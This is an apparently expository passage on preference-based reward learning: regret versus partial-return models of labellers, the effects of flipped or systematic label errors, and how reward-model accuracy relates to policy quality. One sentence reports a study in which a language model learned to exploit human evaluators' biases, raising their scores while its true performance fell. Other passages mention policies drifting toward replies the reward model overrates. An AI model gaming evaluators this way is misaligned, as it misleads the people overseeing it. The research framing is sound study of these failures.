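The regret of a clip is the sum of the regrets of its steps. A model that adds up a score for each step can therefore reproduce labels based purely on regret, however long the clips are. The scores it learns are advantages, not rewards. An advantage measures how much worse an action is than the best one available in the same situation, so the best action has an advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative one. In the example with the goal, a step towards it has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2, although both have a reward of −1.

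Labels conflict when a dataset mixes the two standards. Suppose a delivery van loses 2 points for crossing a brick road and 1 point for driving back along a smooth road. If it crosses the brick road first, it loses 5 points in total on the way to its destination. If it drives back first, it then has to return, and loses 7 in total. Ana compares the points lost in each clip and prefers the smooth road, while Ben compares the decisions and prefers the brick road. If the dataset contains equal numbers of their labels, the model learns that the two moves are equally good, which is wrong by either standard.

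One labeller can also switch between standards. They might add up the penalties in each clip when both look routine, but consider what would happen next when one ends just before a crash.

### A test with human labellers

Knox and colleagues tested which standard people use by teaching 143 people to play a delivery game. Players drove a van around a 10-by-10 grid. They earned $50 for reaching the destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ended the run. Each move cost $1, or $2 on brick. Coins reduced the cost of a move by $1, and roadblocks increased it by $1.

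After practising, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long. The researchers deliberately chose many pairs on which partial return and regret favoured different clips. They then excluded 58 people who did badly on a quiz about the rules and 35 who preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep. This left 50 people and 1,812 labels.

The table shows how well different formulas predicted these labels from the game's true rewards. The loss is cross-entropy on labels held back from fitting, and lower is better.

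| Formula | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Both clips equally likely to win | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Separate weights for V(start), partial return and V(end) | 0.548 |

Regret improved on guessing about 1.6 times as much as partial return did. People also seemed to consider the future. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, they tended to prefer the clip that did more to improve the van's position, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

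The most flexible formula fitted best, and its weights suggest that people followed neither standard exactly. With the weight on reward inside the clip set to 1, the weight on the van's final position was 0.94, close to the 1 that regret requires, but the weight on its starting position was only −0.53, where regret requires −1. A clip could therefore be preferred partly because the van had started in a good place, which no decision in the clip had caused. In general, no reward per step can reproduce labels of this kind. The weights are averages, however, so they could also come from a group in which some people used regret and others used partial return.

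Christiano and colleagues assumed in 2017 that a fixed share of answers is random. Adding this assumption improved none of the formulas, which suggests that labellers who had passed the checks made few mistakes on easy pairs.

Regret's advantage over partial return is probably larger here than it would be for ordinary clips, because so many of the pairs were chosen to separate the two. The participants were also unusual labellers, since they knew the exact value of every event, had played the game, and were the 35% who remained after the exclusions. People watching a robot for two seconds may find it much harder to judge which actions are best.

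The researchers also used each formula to learn reward functions from the labels, then computed the best policy for each reward function. With about 180 labels or more, both formulas always led to nearly optimal policies. With about 20 to 90 labels, the regret formula did so more often.

The formulas differed far more when the researchers removed clips in which a run ended before the third move. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one scores 1, regret then scored 0.999 and partial return scored −12.7.

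### What unlimited labels would reveal

The score of −12.7 has little to do with people's reliability. When two clips have the same number of steps, adding a constant to the reward for every step raises both totals equally, so the predicted preference doesn't change. Labels based on partial return are therefore the same whether each move costs $1 or earns $1. If the program learns that each move earns money, the van will avoid the destination to keep moving. Clips that end early solve this problem because they contain fewer moves that count.

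Labels from an oracle cause the same failure. The failure does not occur when every run has the same length, because the constant then adds the same amount to every policy's return. Many researchers, including Christiano and colleagues, have used fixed-length runs.

This is one case of what Knox and colleagues call a lack of identifiability, where even unlimited labels would not reveal which policies are optimal. They proved that labels based on regret do not have this problem. Clips containing only optimal actions have zero regret and always rank highest, so a complete set of comparisons identifies the optimal actions in every situation.

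Partial return has a further problem when segments contain only one step, as they do when people compare single chatbot replies. Suppose one move earns 10 points and ends a game, while another earns nothing but leads to a move worth 15. The second route is better with a discount factor of 0.9, which makes it worth 13.5 points, but worse with a discount factor of 0.5, which makes it worth 7.5. Labels based on the partial return of single steps would be the same for both discount factors, so they could not show which route the labeller wants. Regret labels would differ, because regret includes the discounted value of what follows.

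Even error-free labels may not show how large a reward is, which matters when an agent must decide whether to take a risk. Suppose a bet wins 11 points or loses 10, with equal odds. The bet is worth taking, but it would not be if a win were worth only 9. A labeller who compares partial returns gives the same labels in both cases, preferring a win to no bet and no bet to a loss. A labeller who compares decisions prefers even a losing bet to no bet when a win is worth 11, and prefers no bet when a win is worth 9.

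Knox and colleagues tested simulated labels on ten grid worlds that contained such a gamble. When the agent could win 1,000 points or lose 50, regret led to a nearly optimal policy in all ten worlds, while partial return did so in none.

These proofs are a reason to prefer regret only if labellers can use it. A labeller would need to know the best action in every situation to calculate regret exactly, and many projects collect preferences because nobody can specify good behaviour that completely.

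### Why the usual method often works anyway

If people's labels are closer to regret, the standard method uses the wrong formula, yet it has trained capable robots and chatbots. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, explain why the mistake often does little harm. A method designed for partial return but trained on regret labels learns advantages and uses them as rewards. If it learns them exactly, no action earns more than 0, and the best action in each situation earns 0. An agent that maximizes these advantages therefore chooses the same actions as one that maximizes the true reward.

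Advantages can even make training faster. In a delivery game, the true reward for reaching the destination may arrive many moves after the decision that mattered, whereas an advantage shows immediately whether a move was good. Across 100 grid worlds, agents learned faster from estimated advantages than from the true reward, but the estimates came from 100,000 error-free simulated labels per world, far more than people usually provide.

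Errors in the estimates can make the agent behave very differently. As with partial return, adding a constant to every step does not change comparisons of equally long clips. Suppose the program overestimates every advantage by 1.5 in the task where the agent loses 1 point per step. A step towards the goal then earns 1.5 points and a step away loses only 0.5, so the agent gains a point each time it paces back and forth, and it never finishes. With exact advantages, no such loop can earn more than 0. The "reward pits" that trapped Atari agents in repetitive movements may have had a similar cause.

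Underestimates can instead make an agent end a task it should continue. To see how often such errors matter, the researchers compared two ways of using the same estimates in 1,080 simulated runs. One agent treated them as rewards, and the other took the action with the highest estimate. Their results differed in only 75 runs (7%). In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which agent would do better from whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total and whether the optimal policy ended the task.

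Adding clips that continue after a task has ended, with a reward of 0 for each extra step, brought the estimates closer to the right level but did not fully correct them. Subtracting the highest estimate in each situation from all the others removed the difference between the agents. The researchers do not recommend this in practice, because it could change the best policy if people had judged by partial return after all.

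In simulations from the 2022 study, programs learned better policies when they treated regret labels as partial-return labels than when they treated partial-return labels as regret labels. If researchers don't know how their labellers judge, partial return may be the safer assumption.

The 2023 paper also interprets chatbot training differently. Developers usually train a chatbot to give the reply with the highest predicted score, without counting the rewards for later replies. This looks short-sighted if the score is a reward, but it is correct if the score is an advantage, which already includes the later consequences. However, labellers can include only the consequences they foresee. The customers who rated a shopping chatbot before learning whether they had bought the right product did not foresee the consequences of their purchases.

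More recent work uses both formulas. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats partial return and regret as the two mainstream models of preference. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) trains language models with regret, on the grounds that people judge a reply against better ones they imagine.

### Different beliefs about what happens next

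The regret model assumes that labellers picture the best possible behaviour after a clip ends. Assmus and colleagues object that people may not know what the best behaviour is, and their own model has labellers extrapolate from the agent's current behaviour. People who want the same thing could then give opposite labels because they expect different things to happen after the clip.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which a robot has to reach a treasure quickly. In the first clip, the robot takes one step to the left edge of a grid. In the second, it takes two steps towards the treasure on the right. A person who thinks the left edge is a dead end prefers the second clip, while someone who thinks the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right prefers the first. Asking both people more questions about these clips would not settle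 which reward is correct, because they already agree on the goal.

Marklund and Van Roy propose that people judge a clip by its partial return plus the reward they expect afterwards, a total they call the bootstrapped return. A program uses the labels to learn both the reward function and the labeller's expectations, which may be wrong. The table shows whether, in tasks that never end, unlimited labels would lead to a reward function that matches the labeller's goal. In the rows on regret, the program is assumed to know how the environment really works.

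| What the labeller uses | Program assumes partial return | Program assumes regret | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs about the environment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

A program that assumes labellers judge by partial return can fail because it treats their expectations about what comes next as rewards. Suppose action x earns nothing and action y earns half a point, but each can lead by chance to a position worth 1 point or −1 point. If x leads to the good position and y to the bad one, the labeller prefers x by 1 to −0.5. If x leads to the bad position and y to the good one, the labeller prefers y by 1.5 to −1. No reward that depends only on the situation and the action can fit both answers. The program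 may rank x above y only because it showed the labeller more pairs in which x was lucky.

Marklund and Van Roy tested their method with two simulated labellers on a grid of 25 cells. Both wanted the robot to reach the same corner, but one wrongly believed the robot could pass through the outer walls. The method recovered nearly the same reward function from each labeller's answers. It needed about 15,000 labels when the two clips in a pair never ended in the same cell.

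Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same cell, because the labeller's expectations were identical and cancelled out. Robots rarely end two clips in exactly the same position, so this would be hard to arrange outside a simple grid. The program also learned from each labeller separately. If a dataset combined labels from people with different beliefs, the program would probably need to estimate each person's expectations.

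### Beliefs about the agent's ability

People may also disagree about how skilled the agent is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. If the cliff road saves 10 points and a fall loses 1,000, the cliff road is worth taking only when the chance of a fall is below 1%. A labeller who thinks the chance is 0.5% will prefer the cliff road, and one who thinks it is 2% will prefer the inland road.

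In this model, labellers judge actions by what they expect this particular agent to do next, whereas regret assumes the best possible behaviour. The most useful belief is the one whose labels lead to the best policy training can produce. If the car will always steer a little unsteadily, labels that assume perfect driving can teach it to take the cliff road and fall off.

Dandekar and colleagues proved a limit on this damage when labellers compare single steps. Suppose the labeller's estimate of one action's value differs by δ from the estimate under the most useful belief. The policy changes only if the error makes a worse action look like the best one, so each use of that action loses at most δ. With a discount factor of γ, the agent's discounted number of future visits to that situation is at most 1/(1 − γ), so the expected return falls by at most δ/(1 − γ). If there are several errors,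 δ is the largest of them.

This guarantee is weak for long tasks. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100. Under the formula, an error of 1 in the labeller's estimate could reduce the return by the full 100.

The researchers then simulated agents in a grid with a goal and two cliff cells. The agents sometimes acted randomly, and the simulated labeller had a belief about how often they did. The table shows the average return for each combination of actual and believed rates.

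| Labeller's belief | Agent never random | Random 10% of the time | Random 30% | Random 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never random | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| Random 10% of the time | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| Random 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| Random 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

A correct belief about how often the agent acted randomly led to the best return in three of the four columns. In the fourth, where the agent acted randomly 10% of the time, labels that assumed a perfect agent worked better. When the agent acted randomly half the time, a labeller who believed it never did so produced a better policy than one who believed it did so 10% of the time, even though the first belief was less accurate.

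To find out whether such beliefs affect real labels, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos. All of them showed legal driving, but in one video of each pair the car drove faster and left less room for error.

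The researchers removed people who failed attention checks and balanced the groups, leaving 46 people in each. They analysed only answers given with extremely high confidence. People who had watched the car crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had watched it drive safely (p = 0.015). If one person were drawn at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would prefer more cautious driving about 66% of the time, counting ties as half.

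Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no introductory video. The crash may also have made people more worried about safety in general without changing what they expected from this car. They wrote more negative comments about the car, which shows that they had noticed its poor driving but does not rule out a general worry about safety.

The researchers did not train a policy on these labels, so the effect on a car trained with them is unknown. Still, the result suggests how labels could conflict within a single training run. A labeller who sees the agent crash in early clips may prefer caution, then prefer speed once the agent is more skilled. Both answers may be sensible for the agent the labeller has in mind, but the program fits one reward function to all the labels.

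## How label errors limit the learned policy

A single reward function has to fit all the labels, so the damage from wrong labels depends on whether they partly cancel out or all bias the fit in the same direction. Random mistakes mostly cancel out, and their remaining effect is easy to calculate.

### The arithmetic of random flips

Suppose a labeller would choose clip A over clip B with probability P, and chance then reverses each answer with probability e. A recorded "A" is either a choice of A that survived or a choice of B that flipped, so its probability is

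(1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e)P.

With an error rate of e, the preferred clip's lead over an even split shrinks from P − ½ to (1 − 2e)(P − ½). If e is below 50%, the preferred clip still wins more often. At 50% the labels contain no information, and above 50% the other clip wins more often.

A smaller lead takes more labels to detect. With n labels on a fairly close pair, the observed share typically varies by about 1/(2√n) through chance. To keep the lead twice as large as this variation, n has to grow as 1/(1 − 2e)². The table shows the number of labels needed when 60% of error-free answers would favour clip A. The last two columns show the reward gaps that the Bradley-Terry model would learn for pairs with true gaps of 1 and 3.

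| Flip rate | Recorded preference for A | Labels needed | Learned gap (true gap 1) | Learned gap (true gap 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 100 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 5% | 59% | 123 | 0.89 | 2.28 |
| 10% | 58% | 156 | 0.78 | 1.83 |
| 20% | 56% | 278 | 0.57 | 1.22 |
| 30% | 54% | 625 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| 40% | 52% | 2,500 | 0.19 | 0.37 |

A reward model learns from labels on many similar pairs rather than thousands of labels on one pair, but roughly the same factor applies to the total. If 40% of the labels are flipped, 500 labels provide about as much information as 20 clean ones.

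Label errors shrink large gaps in learned reward more than small ones, because wrong labels pull harder on clear pairs. If the model has learned a gap of d, a wrong label pulls exp(d) times as hard as a right one, a ratio that Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz derive in *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025). At a gap of 3, one wrong label offsets 20 right ones. With 10% of labels flipped, a gap that should be three times another becomes only 2.4 times as large, which could matter when an agent has to weigh a large risk against a small gain.

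Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers is a special case of the flip formula. If a labeller answers at random 10% of the time, the chance of choosing A is 0.9P + 0.1 × ½ = 0.05 + 0.9P. This equals a 5% flip rate, because half of the random answers are right by luck. If the allowance matches the true error rate, it corrects the shrinkage in the learned gaps, but it cannot restore the lost information, so the program still needs about 23% more labels.

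OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time in 2020, which implies an error rate of about 17% if they were all equally accurate and erred independently. At that rate, deciding which of two closely matched outputs is better would take 2.3 times as many labels as it would with error-free labels.

### Errors that more labels do not remove

The calculation changes if labellers tend to make the same mistake. Suppose 60% of people would choose clip A after watching carefully, but a misleading camera angle lowers this to 45%. A majority of 100 labels will then favour the wrong clip about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,000 almost always. If 40% of the labels were instead flipped at random, a majority of 1,000 would favour the right clip about 90% of the time.

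Systematic errors can also make a policy look better than it is. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) recounts a 2024 study in which a language model trained on human preferences learned to exploit human evaluators' biases. The evaluators' scores for the model rose by 9.4, while its score on the true measure fell by 1.8.

### Flipped labels and recorded robot behaviour

Researchers measure how random label errors affect a policy by flipping a known share of the labels and retraining. Rajaram and colleagues did this with existing human labels for six sets of recordings, each with 100 to 500 labelled pairs. They flipped 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels that were not ties. The table shows normalized scores for the transformer reward model of Kim and colleagues, averaged over eight training runs. "True reward" means that the same offline algorithm used the programmed reward.

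| Recordings | True reward | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping, from a robot's practice | 92 | 74 | 86 | 50 | 59 |
| Hopping, partly expert | 81 | 90 | 79 | 68 | 53 |
| Walking, from a robot's practice | 78 | 74 | 75 | 72 | 62 |
| Walking, partly expert | 108 | 110 | 110 | 109 | 94 |
| Kitchen tasks, "partial" set | 45 | 59 | 59 | 59 | 51 |
| Kitchen tasks, "mixed" set | 54 | 53 | 53 | 45 | 50 |
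| Average | 76 | 77 | 77 | 67 | 61 |

Flipping 10% of the labels had no effect on the average, flipping 20% lowered it by 13%, and flipping 40% lowered it by 20%. SARA, the researchers' own method, averaged 78 with up to 20% of labels flipped and 71 with 40%. Results for single datasets are less reliable. On one hopping dataset, DPPO, an algorithm with no reward model, fell from 108 to 29 when 20% of labels were flipped, but scored 55 when 40% were. With so few labels, it may matter a great deal which ones are flipped.

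The human labels also contained errors before anyone flipped them. Rajaram and colleagues consider error rates of 5–38% realistic and cite an observed disagreement rate of 25% as evidence. By the calculation used for OpenAI's labellers, 25% disagreement implies that each person errs only about 15% of the time. Flipping 10% of such labels would raise the error rate to 22%.

Scores dropped by only 20% on average even though the labels had lost about 96% of their information, so much of the policies' skill must have come from the recordings. The clearest case is the partly expert walking dataset. As the flip rate rose from 0% to 40%, the correlation between the learned and the programmed reward fell from 0.50 to −0.14, but the policy still scored 94. Luu and colleagues' agents had scored about 101 on a walking dataset with no reward.

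However, a reward model with low correlation is not necessarily bad. If it has learned advantages, it can lead to the right policy without matching the programmed reward at each step. On the partly expert hopping dataset with no flipped labels, the transformer's rewards had a correlation of −0.09 with the programmed reward but led to a higher score.

Yang and colleagues avoided these recordings for their main tests because agents can do well on them without a useful reward. They instead used recordings of aimless exploration, with 2,000 computed labels per task. Averaged over four tasks with a four-legged robot, their method's performance declined gradually as the noise ratio rose to 20%, but at 20% it was still better than that of the older methods. On a two-legged robot, performance dropped clearly only at 20%.

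The formula roughly predicts this tolerance. Under it, 2,000 labels with 20% flips are worth 720 clean ones, and in a separate test on the four-legged robot, cutting the labels from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance by only about 10%. Flips would have to reach 34% to lose as much information as that cut. The noise was also milder than its name suggests, because the program replaced some preferences with ties instead of reversing them. If ties and reversals were equally likely, a ratio of 20% reversed only about 10% of the clear preferences.

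### Evenly spread and concentrated errors

The overall error rate can hide large differences between kinds of pairs. Suppose 20 of 100 pairs are close and ten of the 100 labels are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, every kind of pair has a 10% error rate and the reward model still learns the right order for each. If all ten errors fall on close pairs, half of the close labels are wrong and the reward model learns nothing from them, but the other 80 labels are correct. If there were 20 errors instead, all on close pairs, every close label would be wrong and the model would learn the reverse order for those pairs.

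The harm from mislabeling two close clips depends on why they seem close. If their true rewards are almost equal, each reversed label does little harm, although small differences matter more once the agent is skilled. Clips can also seem close because the reward model has not yet learned to distinguish them, and labels on those pairs are the most informative for training it.

Li and colleagues tested the second kind of closeness with a teacher that reversed every label on the pairs with the smallest predicted gaps. Its errors nearly eliminated the return on a running task. On Walker, by contrast, errors linked to joint torques did less damage than random errors, and the difference grew with the error rate. These errors were probably easier to detect with RIME, the algorithm they used.

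Xu, Ye and colleagues ran a similar test on chatbots in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025). A program estimated a flip probability for each pair of replies from their length, how predictable they were to the model, and the difference in their rewards. It reversed every label whose flip probability exceeded a threshold. The researchers then trained a small language model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the model to the labels without a separate reward model.

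Accuracy in the table is how often the trained model ranked two test replies correctly. The win rate is how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's replies to those of the same model before preference training, with each tie counted as half a win.

| Share of labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback: accuracy | 68% | 62% | 59% | 55% | 52% |
| UltraFeedback: win rate | 67% | 60% | 56% | 65% | 64% |
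| HH_Golden: accuracy | 99% | 94% | 84% | 73% | 59% |
| HH_Golden: win rate | 87% | 34% | 30% | 21% | 27% |

On HH_Golden, flipping 10% of the labels barely changed accuracy but made the chatbot worse than before training. On UltraFeedback, the chatbot kept most of its advantage even when it ranked replies little better than chance. Each win rate comes from 1,000 prompts, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the rise from 56% to 65%, though variation between training runs might.

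Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse on HH_Golden to the large difference between its preferred and rejected replies, which come from different sources. Learning from reversed pairs can then push a chatbot towards a whole style of bad reply. Their experiment did not include evenly spread flips, so it does not show how much of the damage came from concentrating the errors. *CompassDPO* (2026) tested random flips and reports that every method got worse as the share of flipped safety labels rose from 0% to 30%, and that plain DPO was highly sensitive to them.

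### Reward-model accuracy and policy quality

When training uses a separate reward model, label errors affect the policy in two stages. They make the reward model less accurate, and training with it may then produce a worse policy. Researchers usually measure the first stage by counting how many held-out pairs the reward model ranks correctly. How well this count predicts the policy's quality depends on which reward models they compare.

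The link between label errors and the learned policy is clearest when reward models differ only in their labels. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), Wen, Lou and colleagues trained ten copies of the same reward model, each with a different share of its labels flipped. They treated each copy in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect versions of it, which gave 90 comparisons. For each comparison, they measured the imperfect model's accuracy and how much of the possible improvement a chatbot achieved by training on it.

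The rank correlation between accuracy and improvement was 0.61 with reinforcement learning and 0.75 with best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes several replies and the reward model picks one. Label errors therefore tended to lead to worse policies, but reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different results.

The link is much weaker when reward models differ in other ways. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 13 publicly available reward models and treated another reward model as the ground truth. The correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the language models' improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. With only 13 reward models, a correlation of that size could be due to chance.

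Other comparisons also show that a reward model's accuracy alone is a poor predictor of chatbot quality. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on a benchmark produced similarly good chatbots. The chatbots did significantly worse when the reward model and the chatbot came from different base models or had trained on different kinds of prompts. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) found that language models did best with moderately accurate reward models.

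Inaccurate labels are still undesirable, but accuracy counts every pair equally, while training depends on some pairs much more than others. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, compared two ways of giving a model information about preference strength. One raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points over the nearest standard method, largely by ranking close pairs better, but did worse on clear ones. They found that improving on close pairs while getting worse on clear ones can lower the quality of the text a model writes.

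### Why the right order can be a poor teacher

Accuracy also ignores the size of the differences between rewards. If a reward model gives three likely replies 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 in the right order, it ranks them perfectly but provides only a weak training signal. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when the rewards for the chatbot's likely replies vary little, however accurate the reward model is. Their lower limit on training time scales as the reward variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the limit.

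The researchers tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of existing replies and the language model's own replies, all labelled by a separate reward model whose scores they treated as the truth. For a sixth reward model, they kept the true order of all replies but reduced the differences between their rewards. They put all rewards on the same scale.

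| Reward model | Accuracy on existing replies | Accuracy on the chatbot's own replies | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on existing replies only | 76% | 59% | 0.31 |
| Trained on half of each | 76% | 64% | 0.56 |
| Trained on the chatbot's replies only | 63% | 66% | 0.63 |
| True order, reduced differences | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |
| True reward | 100% | 100% | 0.26 |

The perfectly accurate reward model with reduced differences between rewards improved the chatbot significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect reward models worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the chatbot's own replies. The second correlation is negative partly because the few models tested included an artificially weakened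 one.

An inaccurate reward model gave only a temporary advantage. With longer training, the true score levelled off sooner than with a more accurate one and sometimes fell, as the chatbot learned to give replies that the reward model overrated. Randomly flipped labels also shrink the differences between rewards, but developers commonly rescale rewards before training, which would undo this effect if all the differences shrank by the same proportion.

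An error can even speed up learning if it stops a policy from getting stuck on a mediocre answer. Suppose a chatbot gives the best reply to a question 1% of the time, a mediocre reply 30% of the time and bad replies otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44. In basic policy-gradient training, the push towards each reply is its probability times its advantage over the average. The push is 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the best reply and 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37 for the mediocre one, so the mediocre reply's probability grows much faster. Once the chatbot gives the mediocre reply almost every time, the average reward is close to 0.8 and the best reply is so rare that training nearly stops.

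If a faulty reward model gives the mediocre reply −1 instead, only the best reply is above average and the chatbot moves towards it. Shang and colleagues proved that the time this saves can be arbitrarily long if the best reply is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes a simplified policy, a single prompt and exact calculations of the average reward. They also showed that many errors are harmless, such as those on replies the chatbot hardly ever produces. Overrating a bad reply is harmful even if the best reply still ranks higher, because the chatbot can get stuck on the bad one.

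These results show why the number of wrong labels does not determine how good the policy will be. They cannot be used to choose helpful errors, since that would require knowing the best reply in advance.

### Behaviour that the labels never covered

A reward model can also be accurate on every kind of behaviour that people labelled but wrong about what the policy does later. Training makes this likely because it moves the policy towards whatever the reward model rates highly, including behaviour the model overrates. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the reward model trained only on existing replies ranked 76% of those replies correctly but only 59% of the chatbot's own. Training a policy with such models worked poorly, and the policy tended to move towards replies they overrated.

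*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tracks a reward model's accuracy during training in a toy problem with a two-dimensional action. The reward model, a network with only four hidden units, was accurate near the first policy's actions. As the policy moved away from them, the model's accuracy fell quickly, and the true reward rose and then declined. The researchers refitted the reward model after 200,000 samples so that it was most accurate near the current policy's actions. Repeating this brought the policy close to the best possible in three rounds, while the standard method stalled.

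The evidence is mixed on whether accuracy tests should use the policy's own replies. When Wen and colleagues tested reward models on replies from the chatbot they were training, the correlation between accuracy and the chatbot's improvement after reinforcement learning was 0.65, compared with 0.61 for replies from a mixture of models. For best-of-n sampling, the correlation was 0.64 with the chatbot's own replies and 0.75 with the mixture. The quality of the replies mattered more than which model wrote them. For reinforcement learning, the most informative test was whether the reward model could tell excellent replies from middling ones, probably because training pushes the chatbot towards the best replies.

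### How to tell whether labels are the limit

A policy could perform poorly because of wrong labels, behaviour that nobody labelled, or a training algorithm that fails to maximize the reward. Researchers can separate these causes by changing one at a time.

| Change | Result if labels are the limit | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the same pairs, correct their labels and retrain | The policy improves | No improvement: the pairs or the training are the limit |
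| Train on the true reward with the same algorithm and data | The policy does well | It does badly: the algorithm or the recordings are the limit |
| Train with no reward, or with shuffled labels | The policy does much worse | It does as well: the task barely depends on the labels |
| Label the current policy's behaviour, with the same labellers | Little improvement | Clear improvement: the old labels did not cover this behaviour |

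The most direct way to test whether label errors limit the policy is to correct the labels on the same pairs, because this leaves coverage and the algorithm unchanged. If the policy improves, collecting more labels of the original quality can show whether the errors were random or systematic, since random errors should gradually average out but systematic ones will remain.

One of Yang and colleagues' tasks, in which a simulated point had to reach one of four corners of a maze, shows why these controls are necessary. With 2,000 error-free computed labels per corner, their method scored 927 for the top left corner and 6 for the bottom right. Better labels could not have solved this problem, because the recordings contained few visits to the bottom right. Even methods with access to the true reward scored at most 236 there, while the best scores for the other corners ranged from 796 to 945.

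Their conclusion that label quality was the main limit on the pen task has less support. Each of the two pen datasets has only 100 labelled pairs, so the lower contradiction rate could easily come from guessing. The researchers could have tested their conclusion by relabelling the same 100 pairs with the programmed reward and retraining.

Real tasks have no true reward, but a small set of careful judgements can take its place. Researchers could take pairs of behaviours from the finished policy and ask both the usual labellers and a panel of experts who have plenty of time to judge them. If the usual labellers make the same mistakes as the reward model, the labels are probably at fault. If the labellers agree with the experts and the reward model does not, the reward model has failed to learn something the labellers could have taught it.

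## Filtering labels, robust training and better questions

When wrong labels limit a policy's performance, researchers can drop doubtful labels or give them less weight, use a training method that tolerates errors, or help people give better answers. Which of these works depends largely on whether the errors are random or shared.

### Training on pairs that people agree about

Gooding and Mansoor tested the simplest filter, agreement between labellers, on the Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' study. From the pairs that more than one person had labelled, they built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each. The first had the pairs with the highest agreement, the second had those with the lowest, the third had the same spread of agreement as the whole dataset, and the fourth was chosen at random. They trained a reward model with 13 billion parameters on each set and tested it on 1,267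 other pairs.

The model trained on the full range of agreement levels was the most accurate, and the one trained on the lowest-agreement data was clearly the worst. The researchers also compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table shows the rank correlations between the two, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual match with the source | Fluency | Relevance |
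|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Full spread | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor then used each reward model to train a small language model and scored its summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much wording a text shares with a human-written one. The set with the full spread of agreement led to the highest scores, and the lowest-agreement set led to the lowest. The highest-agreement set did not improve scores on the two versions of ROUGE that count shared word sequences, although its reward model had been fairly accurate. They suggest that this reward model had learned superficial signs of quality.

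The details are less certain than the overall pattern. The random and full-spread sets had similar agreement, yet their correlations with factual match were 0.69 and 0.35, so the choice of pairs must have mattered a lot. ROUGE is also a poor substitute for asking people which summary they prefer. Still, Metcalf and colleagues' test with walking robots also found that high-agreement pairs did not reliably beat random ones.

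Unanimous pairs can lack the information that matters most for training a reward model. Suppose every unanimous pair compares a standing robot with a fallen one. Any reward function that favours standing fits these labels, whether it rewards speed, penalizes it or gives it no weight. Learning how much speed matters requires pairs such as a fast, wobbly robot and a slow, steady one, and people will disagree about some of those. Pairs of clips that look almost identical are less useful, which may be why the lowest-agreement set did so badly.

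With few votes, unanimity is also partly luck. If 60% of people prefer clip A, three voters will all agree 28% of the time, and 23% of those unanimous votes will be for clip B.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, reached the opposite conclusion about close pairs. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's chatbot data, removed the pairs to which it gave similar rewards, and trained a new reward model on the rest. GPT-4 judged that chatbots did better when trained with reward models built this way. To check that the removed pairs were close, the researchers had GPT-4 label 512 pairs 12 times each. It gave the same answer every time on more than half of the pairs with the largest predicted differences, and on fewer than 40% of those with the smallest.

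They correctly argue, on theoretical grounds, that a single label is a poor estimate of how people would vote on a close pair. But such errors average out over many pairs, so they are not in themselves a reason to drop close pairs. The two experiments may not conflict, because Lin and colleagues started with about 120,000 pairs. After removing 60% of them, they would still have had 24 times as many as Gooding and Mansoor, probably including many fairly close ones.

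### Giving more weight to reliable labellers

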